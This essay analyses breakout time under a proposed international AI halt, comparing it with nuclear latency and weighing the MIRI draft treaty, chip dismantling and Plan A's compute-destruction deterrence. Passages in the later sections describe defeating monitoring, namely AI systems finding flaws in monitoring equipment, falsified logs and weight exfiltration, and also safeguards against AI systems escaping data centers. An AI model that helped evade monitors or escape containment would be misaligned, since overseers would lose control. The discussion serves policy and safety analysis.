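# Breakout time and latent capability under an AI agreement

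## Latency, hedging and breakout time, from nuclear weapons to AI

Breakout time is how long a restrained actor would need to reach a forbidden capability once it decided to break the limits. The term comes from nuclear policy, where it usually means the weeks or months a state would need to make enough material for one bomb. The concept also applies to an agreement to restrain AI, because states and companies that sincerely agreed to stop building more powerful systems would still have the chips, code, trained models and staff to resume.

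People disagree about how much this matters. Some advocates of a halt want to remove most of the means of resuming. Others would leave the chips in place and deter their misuse. Sceptics doubt that restraint can last under either arrangement. Much of the disagreement is about how long breakout would take and whether anyone could lengthen it.

### The nuclear vocabulary

Latent capability, which nuclear specialists call latency, is the unused ability to build something forbidden. It comes from equipment, knowledge and people. A country with a civilian enrichment plant and a few hundred nuclear engineers has a good deal of it, even if its government has never considered building a bomb.

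Hedging means deliberately keeping latent capability so as to have the option of using it later. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite tried to explain why the dozens of nuclear-armed states that forecasters of the 1960s expected never appeared. Part of the answer was "nuclear hedging", which Levite described as a national strategy between pursuing a weapon and rolling back a program. Levite gave most of the credit to the United States for creating a political climate that encouraged governments to hold back. That restraint depends on the climate, and Levite thought some of the governments that had held back might resume weapons work under certain circumstances.

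Outsiders find it hard to tell a hedger from a country that only wants nuclear power, since both may own the same kind of plant. Levite (2019) warned that research on nuclear reversal depends on good primary data, which is hard to get.

Breakout is a rapid move from latent capability to an actual weapon, and a state can attempt it openly or secretly. In an open breakout, the state expels or ignores the inspectors and runs its known plants at full capacity. In a hidden one, it relies on a secret program, meaning forbidden development that a party to the agreement hides from inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that civilian nuclear material stays in civilian use, also plans for cheating at plants it already knows about. A state might remove a bomb's worth of material at once, or take small amounts over an accounting period. To hide the loss, it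 might falsify records, install dummy fuel assemblies, or borrow material from another site while inspectors are there.

Inspectors have had more trouble with secret sites than with declared ones. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, found that the older IAEA system, built around declared facilities, repeatedly missed undeclared ones. After Iraq came close to a weapon despite inspections, governments strengthened the system considerably. Baker knows of no major failure since, but the record contains at most a few serious attempts at cheating and would not include a program that nobody has found.

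An open breakout and a hidden one differ mainly in how much warning they give the other parties. The response window is the time those parties have to detect a breakout, decide what to do and act before it succeeds. If a country sends inspectors home, the other parties know almost at once, but a secret program may be most of the way to its goal before anyone notices.

### How the nuclear count works

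Calculating breakout time starts with an amount of nuclear material. The IAEA uses the "significant quantity", roughly the amount at which it can no longer rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains an explosion, for highly enriched uranium, and 8 kilograms for plutonium. Natural uranium contains only about 0.7% uranium-235. Enrichment, usually in centrifuges, raises that share, and weapon designers want it near 90%.

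Engineers measure the effort of enrichment in separative work units and the capacity of a plant in units per year. The rest is division:

breakout time = separative work still needed for one significant quantity ÷ separative work the plant can do per year

A hypothetical plant with a capacity of 5,000 units a year would need about thirteen months to produce one significant quantity at 90% enrichment from natural uranium, which takes about 5,400 units. If the state already has a large enough stock of reactor fuel enriched to 3.5%, about 1,500 units remain and the time falls below four months. From a stock at 20%, it is about three weeks. The exact figures depend on how much uranium-235 the operator leaves in the waste. Most of the enrichment work is in the early stages, so a nuclear agreement has to limit stockpiles and enrichment levels as well as centrifuges. The 2015 deal with Iran used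 all three limits to hold breakout time at about a year.

This figure covers only the time needed to get the material. The IAEA estimates that turning it into finished metal parts takes another seven to ten days if the state starts with highly enriched uranium metal, and another one to three weeks if it starts with an oxide. Those estimates assume that the workshops exist, technicians have already tested the process, and the non-nuclear parts of the bomb are ready. Analysts count material anyway because, as Baker explains, getting it is the hardest step, and designing and assembling a bomb is relatively simple.

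The amount is a convention, and experts contest it. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, stresses that it is neither a minimum nor a critical mass, and notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms of plutonium where the IAEA uses 8. *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* repeats an earlier argument from the NRDC, an American environmental group, that the values for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be cut by a factor of about eight. At the lower uranium value, the invented plant would need seven weeks from natural uranium instead of thirteen months, with the same centrifuges. Lowering the values would be expensive for the IAEA, which is chronically short of money. Moore estimates that halving the plutonium figure would require inspections about twice as often.

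### The AI counterparts

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training makes or improves a model by repeatedly running examples through it on chips, measuring the errors and adjusting the weights slightly. Inference is running a finished model, as when a chatbot answers a question. A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability anyone has reached.

Training an AI model consists of arithmetic operations, called FLOP, and researchers measure the size of a training run by its total FLOP. Nvidia's H100, a data-center chip introduced in 2022, performs at most about 10^15 FLOP per second in the number format common in training. Since companies own many kinds of chip, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, so that a chip twice as fast as an H100 counts as two. The time needed to train a forbidden model is the FLOP it would require divided by the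 speed the available chips reach in practice, and nuclear breakout time is calculated in the same way.

Latent capability in AI lies in chips, model weights, methods and code, and skilled people. Chips resemble centrifuges more than uranium because they do the work and can be reused. They are also hard to make, and the most advanced ones require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Model weights correspond loosely to a stock of partly enriched uranium, because whoever has a copy can train it further instead of starting from nothing. Better methods reach the same capability with less computing power, which researchers call algorithmic progress, and developers who have learned them will still know them after an agreement takes effect. Skilled people also have knowledge that no one has written down.

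There is no accepted formula for combining the four. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian nonprofit that favors an international halt. It proposes controls on specialized chips and better security for weights and algorithmic secrets. One of its roughly 400 open questions is how long an actor would need, from different starting points, to produce its own AI chips, build a data center or reach a given level of capability. The answer would be the actor's breakout time, and the training run is only one part of it.

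### Where chips and uranium part ways

Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to less than 5%, which is useless in a bomb without further enrichment, so inspectors have a physical difference to measure. An AI chip, however, looks the same whether it is serving customers or training a forbidden model. Lawful demand may also keep adding chips for as long as an agreement lasts. This would create a compute overhang, a stock of computing power that isn't used for forbidden work but would speed it up if restraint ended. Latent capability could then grow every year without anyone intending to hedge.

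Unlike uranium, software can be copied. If someone takes 25 kilograms of uranium from a store, inspectors with scales and good records have a chance of detecting the loss. Baker adds that uranium and plutonium are rare and emit radiation, which makes them unusually easy to track. A thief who copies model weights leaves the original in place. If a model is open-weight, anyone can download its weights, including a non-signatory (a state that has not joined the agreement), and the developer cannot recall the copies.

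The difference between nuclear weapons and AI that most affects breakout time is that a stronger AI model speeds up development of the next one. A stock of enriched uranium reduces the work that remains but does not make the centrifuges run faster. A capable model reduces the remaining work, since developers can build on it, and also speeds up that work by writing code and helping to design experiments. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* therefore concludes that the spread of seemingly harmless models is still dangerous if they could assist AI research. Freezing AI at a higher capability level thus shortens breakout time by more than the reduction in remaining work would suggest.

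All of this assumes that the parties know what they have forbidden. Everyone agrees on what a nuclear explosion is, despite the argument about kilograms. An AI agreement could instead forbid training runs above a certain number of FLOP, which inspectors could in principle count. But algorithmic progress would weaken that limit. If new methods halve the computing power a capability requires, a run at the limit achieves what once took twice as much computing power. Baker therefore suggests that such thresholds would need updating.

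The agreement could instead name a capability. One of Baker's illustrations is a rule that training must stop once a model's skill at cyberattacks reaches a set level on an objective benchmark. This is closer to what people fear, but the treaty then depends on how well the test measures that skill. Breakout time is even harder to estimate for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that substantially surpasses humanity at everything of strategic importance. No one has built such a system, so no one knows how much computing power it takes. A breakout estimate for AI means little without a stated end point, because two careful analysts who choose different ones can reach estimates that are years apart.

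### Where diplomacy stands in December 2026

Any serious agreement would need the consent of the United States and China, whose talks on AI have so far produced no limits. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, reported that the two countries held a dialogue on AI in September 2026, while President Donald Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails. Trump and President Xi Jinping then met for two days in Washington. The summit ended without a formal AI agreement, according to Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis*, but the two governments announced a continuing dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for contacting each other about AI incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

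The American and Chinese announcements quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) use different terms for AI. The White House wrote of "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council wrote of "AI". This is awkward for arms control because many proposals use "superintelligence" for what they would forbid, while official American usage now applies the word to all AI, including chatbots.

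In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides would share testing methods and set up a direct alert channel for serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Trump also told reporters that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails", but gave no details. Bessent added that both leaders wanted humans involved in major military decisions, which Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, called "the lowest imaginable bar for cooperation". Such a rule governs how armed forces use AI but doesn't limit how powerful developers can make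 it.

The two sides share some worries about AI. Thorbecke notes that a Chinese policy framework released in September explicitly added the risk of losing control of AI, and that Tang Jie, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Zhipu, said AI that improves itself will require international cooperation. So far the firmest limits on anyone's latent capability are American export controls, which China has not agreed to and which protect the American lead. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department moved to tighten China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in data centers abroad, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

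As of early December 2026, the United States and China have no binding agreement limiting the training of frontier models. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, and they still have import duties and a tariff truce to settle.

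## The case for removing the means to rebuild

Some advocates of a halt think it will last only if getting back to the frontier would take years. A government that could resume development within weeks might leave the agreement in any crisis, and its rivals, knowing this, might leave first. On this view, the agreement has to limit chips and research as well as finished models.

The most detailed plan of this kind is the MIRI draft agreement, named after the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out its fifteen articles with commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). They believe that superintelligence built with present methods could cause human extinction, that nobody yet knows how to prevent this, and that a halt might have to last for decades. They estimate that the nearest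 Chinese company would catch up in about six months if the United States stopped alone, and that the next closest actor would probably need a couple of years if only the United States and China stopped. They therefore want the two countries to lead a coalition that includes nearly every other country.

### The limits on training and chips

The draft would ban any training run above 10^24 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to submit its code, its data and a FLOP estimate. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run, which could use only techniques from an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission.

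A stricter cap of 10^23 FLOP would apply to further training of existing models. By mid-2025 there were 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP, many of them open-weight. Governments could not stop people from running those, but they could try to prevent large improvements to them.

Developers already train models with more compute than these limits allow. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3×10^24 FLOP to train. Scher and colleagues set the limits low because nobody can predict how much training makes a model dangerous, and because they wanted a margin for algorithmic progress.

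A limit on FLOP does little by itself to lengthen breakout time, because a compliant data center could exceed it the next day. The draft also limits who may hold chips, and where. Within 120 days, each party would have to locate every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents and bring it into a declared, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few hobbyists. Large data centers could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips and use them remotely.

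Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly clusters of different sizes could reach the two thresholds. They assumed the chips run at half their top speed in a low-precision number format, which gives about 10^15 FLOP per second for each H100. They also proposed a date by which governments should be monitoring clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents in cluster | Time to 10^22 FLOP | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Target date for monitoring |
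|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | day 1 |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 12 days | day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 117 days | day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | year 2 |

For all but the largest clusters, the target date falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a forbidden run. The last row is somewhat inconsistent with the 120-day deadline in the treaty text, because governments are evidently expected to still be looking for the smallest clusters long after that deadline.

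The table shows how long it takes to break the rule. Building superintelligence would take much longer. A run of 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit, would take about 12 days on 100,000 H100s and about 200 years on 16. Nobody knows whether 10^26 FLOP would be enough for superintelligence, but the difference in time explains the 16-chip limit. A small cluster is nearly useless for a large run unless someone can make many such clusters work together.

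Moving 100,000 chips to a declared, monitored site does not slow them down, so a government that expelled the inspectors would have a short breakout time. The draft relies on the other parties noticing quickly and knowing which buildings to disable. Consolidation helps those parties use the response window but does little to lengthen it.

### Why the draft restricts research too

Better methods would gradually undo the limits on chips. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the FLOP needed to reach a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. If that trend continued, keeping the same protection would mean lowering the 16-chip limit to about five chips after one year and about two after two years. After three years, even a single H100 would exceed the limit. Eventually governments would have to monitor ordinary home computers, which Scher and colleagues consider morally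 undesirable and perhaps impossible.

Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the 2017 design behind today's language models, cut the FLOP required by a factor of about seven, equivalent to roughly two years of normal progress. A jump might not give the parties time to adjust their thresholds, as a steady decline in required FLOP would. An approach to AI very different from today's might need few chips from the start.

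The draft would therefore restrict research on better training methods for general-purpose models and on training spread over many sites. It would also restrict research on chip design and manufacturing, partly because more efficient chips draw less power and are easier to hide. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organizations. The authors estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, which makes this oversight more feasible than it sounds. But they admit that a few people pursuing a different approach on common hardware would be hard to find.

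I would not treat the research rules as a guarantee, then, though they could slow the decline in breakout time.

If new methods leaked anyway, the head of the coalition's technical body could immediately tighten the thresholds for thirty days. The United States and China would both have to agree to keep them tighter for longer.

The draft also assumes that permitted models cannot do much AI research. Scher and colleagues thought this was true in August 2025, and warned that once a model could automate much of AI development, governments would have to police inference as well as training. AI models now noticeably speed up work on their successors, so a government adopting the draft today would probably need those extra controls.

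### Production, withdrawal and the council

Two further rules are aimed at hedging, and the first covers chip production. Monitors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared site, and the coalition could cap annual output so that no party accumulates enough chips for a rapid breakout. Sales of chip-making equipment would face more scrutiny than sales of chips, because chips last only a few years while a factory keeps producing them. Scher and colleagues worry that a country could join, build up a chip industry under the agreement's protection and then leave.

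Under the second rule, a state leaving the agreement would have to give 12 months' notice and, during that time, hand over or disable its large chip clusters and chip-making equipment. The rule is meant to stop states from doing what North Korea did when it left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept its weapons program. A government already set on breaking out would presumably ignore the rule, in which case the draft allows the other parties to respond with sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes.

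An executive council, initially just the United States and China, would run the agreement by consensus, which makes it hard for either country to weaken the rules alone. But a surprise inspection of a suspected site would also need consensus, so the agreement as written would let either country block one on its own territory. Each would still have its own intelligence services, and a refusal would arouse suspicion.

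### What it would cost

Scher and colleagues concede that the world would lose the benefits of stronger general-purpose AI, though people could keep using existing models. The United States would give up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets would bear losses. Inspections could expose commercial or military secrets. The draft agreement would allow less intrusive checks at sensitive sites, though other parties might find this unfair.

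They also acknowledge that governments could abuse the power to centralize chips, monitor training and track researchers. They answer that the present course is worse, because control of a superintelligence might rest with one to ten people. But that comparison applies only if someone can control a superintelligence, and they think developers are not on track to achieve that.

One objection raised in the discussion of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* was that limits on publishing research would make it harder for the public to judge AI risks and developers' safety claims. *AI 2040* presents Plan A, a rival proposal from July 2026 for a US-China deal that would delay superintelligence to 2040 while allowing the stock of chips to grow. Supporters of Plan A also argue that safety researchers need capable models to study. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for safety evaluations but expresses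 doubt that AI systems could be trusted to solve the safety problem quickly.

### Dismantling the chips and factories

The MIRI draft leaves the chips in place, which Scher and colleagues acknowledge may make breakout time too short. They write that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments decommissioned both the chips and the industry that makes them. But they expect monitoring to work, so they doubt that the extra time is worth losing all the chips' lawful uses.

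The AI researcher David Krueger would accept that loss. His April 2026 essay, *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, proposes getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that build them. The industry depends on a handful of companies in the United States and countries friendly to it, including the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, ASML, and ASML's German lens supplier, Zeiss. Governments could buy out the companies and pay a premium to anyone who handed in unaccounted-for chips. They might also have to watch former employees to make sure nobody secretly restarted the work.

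Krueger argues that consumers would lose little besides AI, because phones and laptops have not improved much recently. This seems too optimistic. As Scher and colleagues note, some of the processes used to make AI chips are also used to make smartphone chips, so closing the factories would affect much more than AI.

*What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, also says that replicating the supply chain would likely take over a decade, even for advanced countries. But a country that had recently run chip factories would still have experienced engineers, and might rebuild faster than a newcomer. However, Krueger points out that no single TSMC employee knows the whole process, so dispersing the teams would destroy some of the knowledge.

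Krueger expects dismantling to work less well the longer governments wait, as chips spread and open-weight models improve. In *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Forethought makes a related case for banning new chips and factories first. Governments could lift the ban if it proved unnecessary, but they would be very reluctant to destroy valuable data centers that already existed. Unlike MIRI, Forethought would let software advance slowly in the meantime. It concedes that software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret programs, and that gains from larger models are probably safer than gains from new methods.

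Even some people who worked on Plan A see merit in a stricter approach. One of its authors wrote that a full shutdown "might even be better", and a contributor guessed, without giving a calculation, that tight limits on chip supply could provide 15 to 30 years in many scenarios, even if research continued.

A further option is to delete the weights of the strongest models. In September 2026 one advocate of a pause proposed destroying at least the weights of OpenAI's GPT-6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable 5.1, so that anyone breaking out would start from a weaker model. Under the proposal, which aims for a breakout time of two to three years, a pause that kept a stronger model would have to allow fewer chips.

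### Small hidden stocks

No search would find every chip. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* gives the AI Futures Project's estimate that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. If the world had, say, 10 million H100-equivalents, the remaining 1.5% would be 150,000. By the table's arithmetic, those chips could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in under two hours.

Opponents of dismantling argue that a secret stock of chips would matter more in a world with few other chips. Under Plan A, a secret program with 100,000 chips would be tiny compared with the lawful data centers, so it would give its country little advantage over others. If everyone else had given up their chips, the same program might be the most powerful AI project in the world. Over a decade, while countries negotiated over restarting AI, it could improve its methods by a factor of ten or a hundred and end up a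 few years from automating AI research.

Supporters of dismantling reply that the program would struggle to turn a strong model into power. It would need new chip factories, robots or weapons, and in a world without advanced computing, other countries would probably notice the buildup and could bomb it. Under Plan A, a secretly trained model might instead take over data centers and robots that already existed. Hidden chips would also wear out, perhaps after about five years of use, and the program would have nowhere to buy replacements. It could make its supply last longer by keeping some chips in storage, but not indefinitely.

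This reply is more convincing when the danger is a government seeking military dominance than when it is the one that worries MIRI most, a superintelligence that could do catastrophic harm without first building up industry. Such a system would give little warning in either world. Scher and colleagues stress that, for this danger, the absolute number of unmonitored chips matters as well as their share of the total. Dismantling the lawful stock would not increase the number of hidden chips, and closing the factories would stop anyone from replenishing the hidden stock.

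## The case for keeping the chips and deterring their misuse

Dismantling the chip industry would lengthen breakout time, but the world would lose everything else that chips do. Other proposals accept a short breakout time and try to make breaking out pointless by ensuring that the other parties could either match the breakout or take away the means to carry it out. Nuclear strategists debated this idea decades before anyone applied it to AI.

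### Deterrence without weapons

In *The Abolition* (1984), the American writer Jonathan Schell accepted that nobody can abolish the knowledge of how to build a nuclear weapon, and proposed using that knowledge for deterrence. The nuclear powers would destroy their bombs but keep the ability to make more, so a government thinking of cheating would know that its victims could rearm and retaliate. Schell called this weaponless deterrence, in which "factory would deter factory". He would also have allowed defenses strong enough to blunt an attack by a government that had hidden a few bombs.

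Michael Mazarr, an American defense analyst, developed a more cautious version in *Virtual Nuclear Arsenals* (1995). Governments would take their warheads apart and store the components separately under monitoring. Nobody would have a usable weapon, but the existing nuclear powers could reassemble some warheads fairly quickly. Both writers argue that latent capability helps keep disarmament stable.

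The economist Thomas Schelling, known for work on the strategy of conflict, thought a world that had given up nuclear weapons would be dangerous. In *A World Without Nuclear Weapons?* (2009), he predicted that a dozen or so countries would have "hair-trigger mobilization plans" to rebuild their weapons, and plans to strike each other's nuclear facilities first. In a crisis, each would be afraid that another country would rebuild first.

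The disagreement depends on how much a head start matters. If a state that finished its first bombs two weeks before its rivals could stop them from finishing theirs, every government would have to start building as soon as it suspected another of doing so. Two weeks would matter much less if the rivals had scattered and protected their factories.

A head start in AI is probably worth more, since a stronger model speeds up work on the next one. Retaliating in kind also makes less sense, because a country that answered a rushed attempt at superintelligence with its own would add to the danger it was trying to deter. Plan A therefore relies on threatening to destroy the offender's computing power instead.

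### Plan A step by step

Plan A is a year-by-year scenario offered as a recommendation. According to the AI Futures Project, superintelligence would arrive in 2030 without a deal, ten years earlier than under the plan. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the project, told Lawfare in August 2026 that he personally expects it before 2030 if nobody intervenes.

Under the deal that the blogger hardlyworking1 describes in *Executive summary*, each country first declares its computing infrastructure, and all new training halts while governments negotiate. By 2030 the monitoring is ready and training can resume under new rules.

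The United States and China first take joint control of the chip supply. They tell chip designers and factories to sell only to licensed customers, and they move nearly all existing chips into licensed data centers that the other country's auditors can enter. According to Astral Codex Ten, the monitoring equipment should take one or two years to prepare. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, Kokotajlo's side estimates that the first equipment would cost single-digit billions of dollars and add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data center.

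Companies also have to publish their research. In Axios' *New warning calls for slowing race to superintelligence*, Kokotajlo says he wants them to be open about "everything but the model weights". The companies' conversations with customers stay private. Each country's regulators supervise its own companies, and everyone else can follow the research.

Capability then rises under a cap that the two governments raise together. Most of the improvement is supposed to come from more chips, while regulators hold back new algorithms. The world's stock of computing power grows about fivefold a year from 2030 to 2033, then by roughly 25% to 100% a year from 2034 to 2040.

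In the mid-2030s the parties stop development again, when AI matches the best human experts but works faster and more cheaply. Huge numbers of these systems then work on alignment, the problem of making AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. If they have solved it by around 2040, development resumes and continues to superintelligence; otherwise the stop continues.

Commentators date "the pause" differently because the scenario includes more than one pause. Forethought dates it from about 2030, when the restrictions on algorithms begin. Astral Codex Ten uses the term for the stop in the mid-2030s and says it lasts roughly ten years, although the scenario's dates allow about five.

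### Why its authors would rather add chips

Kokotajlo prefers chips to algorithms mainly because governments can destroy chips if the deal collapses, but cannot make people forget an algorithm. He also suspects that new kinds of AI are riskier than larger versions of a familiar kind, because safety techniques that worked on the old design may fail on a new one.

Developers could also use extra computing power to make AI safer. Today's models usually write out their reasoning in words, which lets people check it. Future models may instead reason in neuralese, internal numbers that nobody can read, because it is more efficient. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much computing power, Kokotajlo argues, a developer whose supply was growing quickly could make up the difference in a year or two. That estimate holds for the early 2030s, when a tenfold increase would take about 17 months.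 At the slower growth planned after 2034, it would take around five years.

It is less clear how the plan would restrain algorithmic progress. Mandatory publication is supposed to help, since a company gains little from a discovery it must hand to its rivals. But researchers often publish for prestige, and Google published the transformer voluntarily. According to a comment in the AI Futures Project's discussion of the plan, a co-author has since conceded on a podcast that most of the restraint would have to come from regulators.

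One critic in that discussion imagined a case in which an Indian company publishes a vague paper about a training dataset and a lenient regulator approves it. Academics suspect that the model has become more capable, but ordinary benchmarks don't show it. By the time American officials raise the matter, European and American companies have copied the method, and nobody wants a diplomatic fight over it. The critic guessed that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by at most a factor of two.

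*Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* makes this worry harder to dismiss. It says regulators would set "a low floor" by banning the most obviously dangerous research practices. The imaginary Indian dataset would pass easily. A rule strict enough to catch it would require officials to judge many ordinary-looking papers, which is much harder than counting chips.

### Mutually assured compute destruction

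By the mid-2030s, the chips built under the deal would have shortened everyone's breakout time. Plan A addresses this with mutually assured compute destruction, an arrangement that lets each side destroy the other's new data centers if the deal breaks down.

The proposal combines two methods. The first is to make new American chips depend on a regular coded message from China to keep running, and Chinese chips depend on one from the United States. The second is to build data centers where the rival's troops could reach them. The United States might build its new ones in Mongolia, and China might build its own in Canada. Kokotajlo expects that staff facing capture would wreck the chips.

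Putting the data centers abroad is meant to limit escalation if one is attacked. A missile strike on Northern Virginia, which has many American data centers, could easily start a world war. Kokotajlo thinks the loss of a site in Mongolia would be less likely to start one. If Canada or Mongolia refused to host the data centers, he would look for other countries, and he thinks money, part-ownership and a say in AI development would attract some.

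Some strategists argued in 2025 that rival powers would sabotage any project that looked like a bid for AI dominance. Plan A would make the data centers vulnerable to sabotage from the start, but it would expose only the chips added after the deal. Each country would keep about as many chips in storage as it held before the deal, and the arrangement would not threaten those.

If the destruction worked, the parties would return to roughly the number of chips they had in 2030, when Kokotajlo imagines superintelligence might have been a year away. Breakout time would then be less than a year, because developers would still know whatever they had learned since.

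### The compute-overhang objection

In July 2026, Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, made the most developed case against this design. Davidson is sympathetic to Plan A overall, but compares the new data centers to dry tinder piled in a city while a fire is held outside the gates. The fire stands for an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems take over AI research and each generation speeds up work on the next.

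Davidson's arithmetic uses the plan's own figures. Three years of fivefold annual growth multiply computing power by about 100 by the start of 2033. Another year of fivefold growth and six years of slower growth multiply it by about 100 again by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase in computing power makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. Two tenfold increases would therefore make it about 25 times faster (5 × 5), and four would make it about 625 times faster, which Davidson rounds to 600.

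However, some of the research might not speed up at all. A commenter replied to Davidson that more chips don't shorten an experiment that needs a week to produce a result. To fit a year of progress into a day, AI researchers would have to get around practically every such delay. The last row of the table shows how much this could matter, using an invented figure of 5% of the year, or 18 days, for waiting time that no number of chips could shorten.

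| | Start of 2033 | 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power compared with 2030 | about 100 times | about 10,000 times |
| Speed of an intelligence explosion | 25 times | about 600 times |
| Length, if it would have taken a year in 2030 | 2 weeks | 14 hours |
| Length, if 18 days cannot be shortened | 1 month | under 3 weeks |

The reply weakens the figure for 2040 far more than the one for 2033, because even a small amount of unavoidable waiting turns hours into weeks. But three weeks is still very little time for governments to agree that a violation has happened and respond. Both figures also depend on the fivefold estimate. If each tenfold increase only doubled the speed, the explosion would take three months in 2033 and about three weeks in 2040, before allowing for any waiting.

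Kokotajlo does not dispute the basic point. He told 80,000 Hours that something a year away in 2029 might be a month away by 2033, which he called extremely scary.

Davidson points out that the overhang includes algorithms as well as chips. Companies would publish new algorithms even when regulators banned their use, so a defector could adopt all the banned ones at once. More countries and companies would also acquire enough chips to attempt an intelligence explosion. As in the nervous world Schelling described, each would have reason to fear that another was about to start, and so to start first. They would have weeks or less to respond.

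The overhang matters less the more dangerous AI would be without a deal. Davidson notes that if an intelligence explosion in 2030 were 99% likely to kill everyone, a faster one later could hardly be worse. But if chip shortages would have prevented an explosion altogether, and the risk of extinction was 10%, Plan A could create the danger it is meant to avoid.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

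Compute destruction works only if the other parties notice a violation in time, and Davidson doubts that they would. A defector could tamper with the monitoring equipment, perhaps using millions of expert-level AI systems to search for flaws in it. If detection took several days, the intelligence explosion might already be over. The defector might also have copied out its model weights and research before losing the data center, which would give it a head start in the next race. Davidson suggests that developers everywhere should train their models to refuse to look for flaws in monitoring equipment.

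Kokotajlo relies on publication to catch cheating quickly. Government auditors who visited monthly would leave a company a month to cheat, and might not understand what they saw. Under Plan A, activity logs would go online in real time, where rival companies with an incentive to complain could read them. This should work well against a company that openly stretches the rules, but less well against Davidson's defector, who would falsify the logs.

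Plan A includes safeguards against copying a model's weights. According to Astral Codex Ten, network connections would be so slow that sending the weights out of a data center would take decades, and guards would search people for storage devices. These measures are designed mainly to keep AI systems from escaping. A government that controlled the building could presumably order its guards to let storage devices through.

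Destroying the chips quickly is also difficult, because a defector could disable the shutdown mechanism in advance and fly in troops to defend the site. Davidson would therefore ban each country from keeping military forces near its own data centers. That might work for two countries, but a third complicates it. If Europe caught up, some of its data centers might be within China's reach and others within America's. The United States would then have to trust China to destroy the ones within its reach, and China and Europe could cheat together. Kokotajlo also expects governments to argue over who should have the power to destroy what, and thinks this could prevent a good agreement.

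Davidson worries most that nobody would order a strike on a cheater's data centers. Nuclear deterrence works because an attacker expects the victim to strike back. Under this agreement, the country enforcing it would strike first, so fear of retaliation would discourage enforcement. If the United States cheated, China could either destroy the American data centers and lose its own, or keep its own and join the AI race.

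China would have a further reason to hold back. In the scenario, the United States has 35% of the world's computing power in 2040 and China has 20%. The stored chips are still divided according to the older distribution, in which the United States has 80% and China has 8%. Davidson calculates that carrying out the threat would reduce China's computing power from about half the American level to a tenth. By the same figures, the United States would improve its relative position by punishing China, so the American threat is more believable than the Chinese one.

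The losses would also extend far beyond data centers. A defector that kept its chip factories could soon replace what it had lost, and one that kept its robots could soon rebuild the factories, so the plan would let the rival destroy factories and robots as well. In a scenario where the economy grows by about 85% in a year and only 8% of Americans still have jobs by 2036–37, destroying them would mean destroying most of the physical economy. Davidson expects companies to lobby against that much harder than Nvidia lobbied against export controls.

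Kokotajlo answers that the loss is meant to be enormous, because he doesn't want countries destroying each other's chips over a tariff. Suppose a Chinese company began work on a method that let AI learn continuously on the job but broke existing safety techniques. If the US government found this worrying but not terrifying, it would use ordinary pressure such as tariffs. It would destroy China's chips only to prevent something worse than losing its own.

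Kokotajlo accepts that this leaves room for a bad outcome. A new American president might let companies begin an intelligence explosion because the companies believed they had made it safe. Other countries might be unconvinced but unwilling to wreck their economies over a danger that would probably not materialize. The United States would go ahead despite their threats, and they could only hope that it turned out well. Kokotajlo still prefers this to the present course, since the world would have had several more years to study the problem. That is a reasonable defense of Plan A against doing nothing, but it doesn't answer someone who would rather not have built the chips.

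A critic of the AI Futures Project complained that the plan has no procedure for settling disputes before anyone destroys anything, and asked whether the project wanted "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". An agreed series of warnings and lesser penalties would help with ambiguous cases, but it would also take time, which might be the parties' scarcest resource by the late 2030s.

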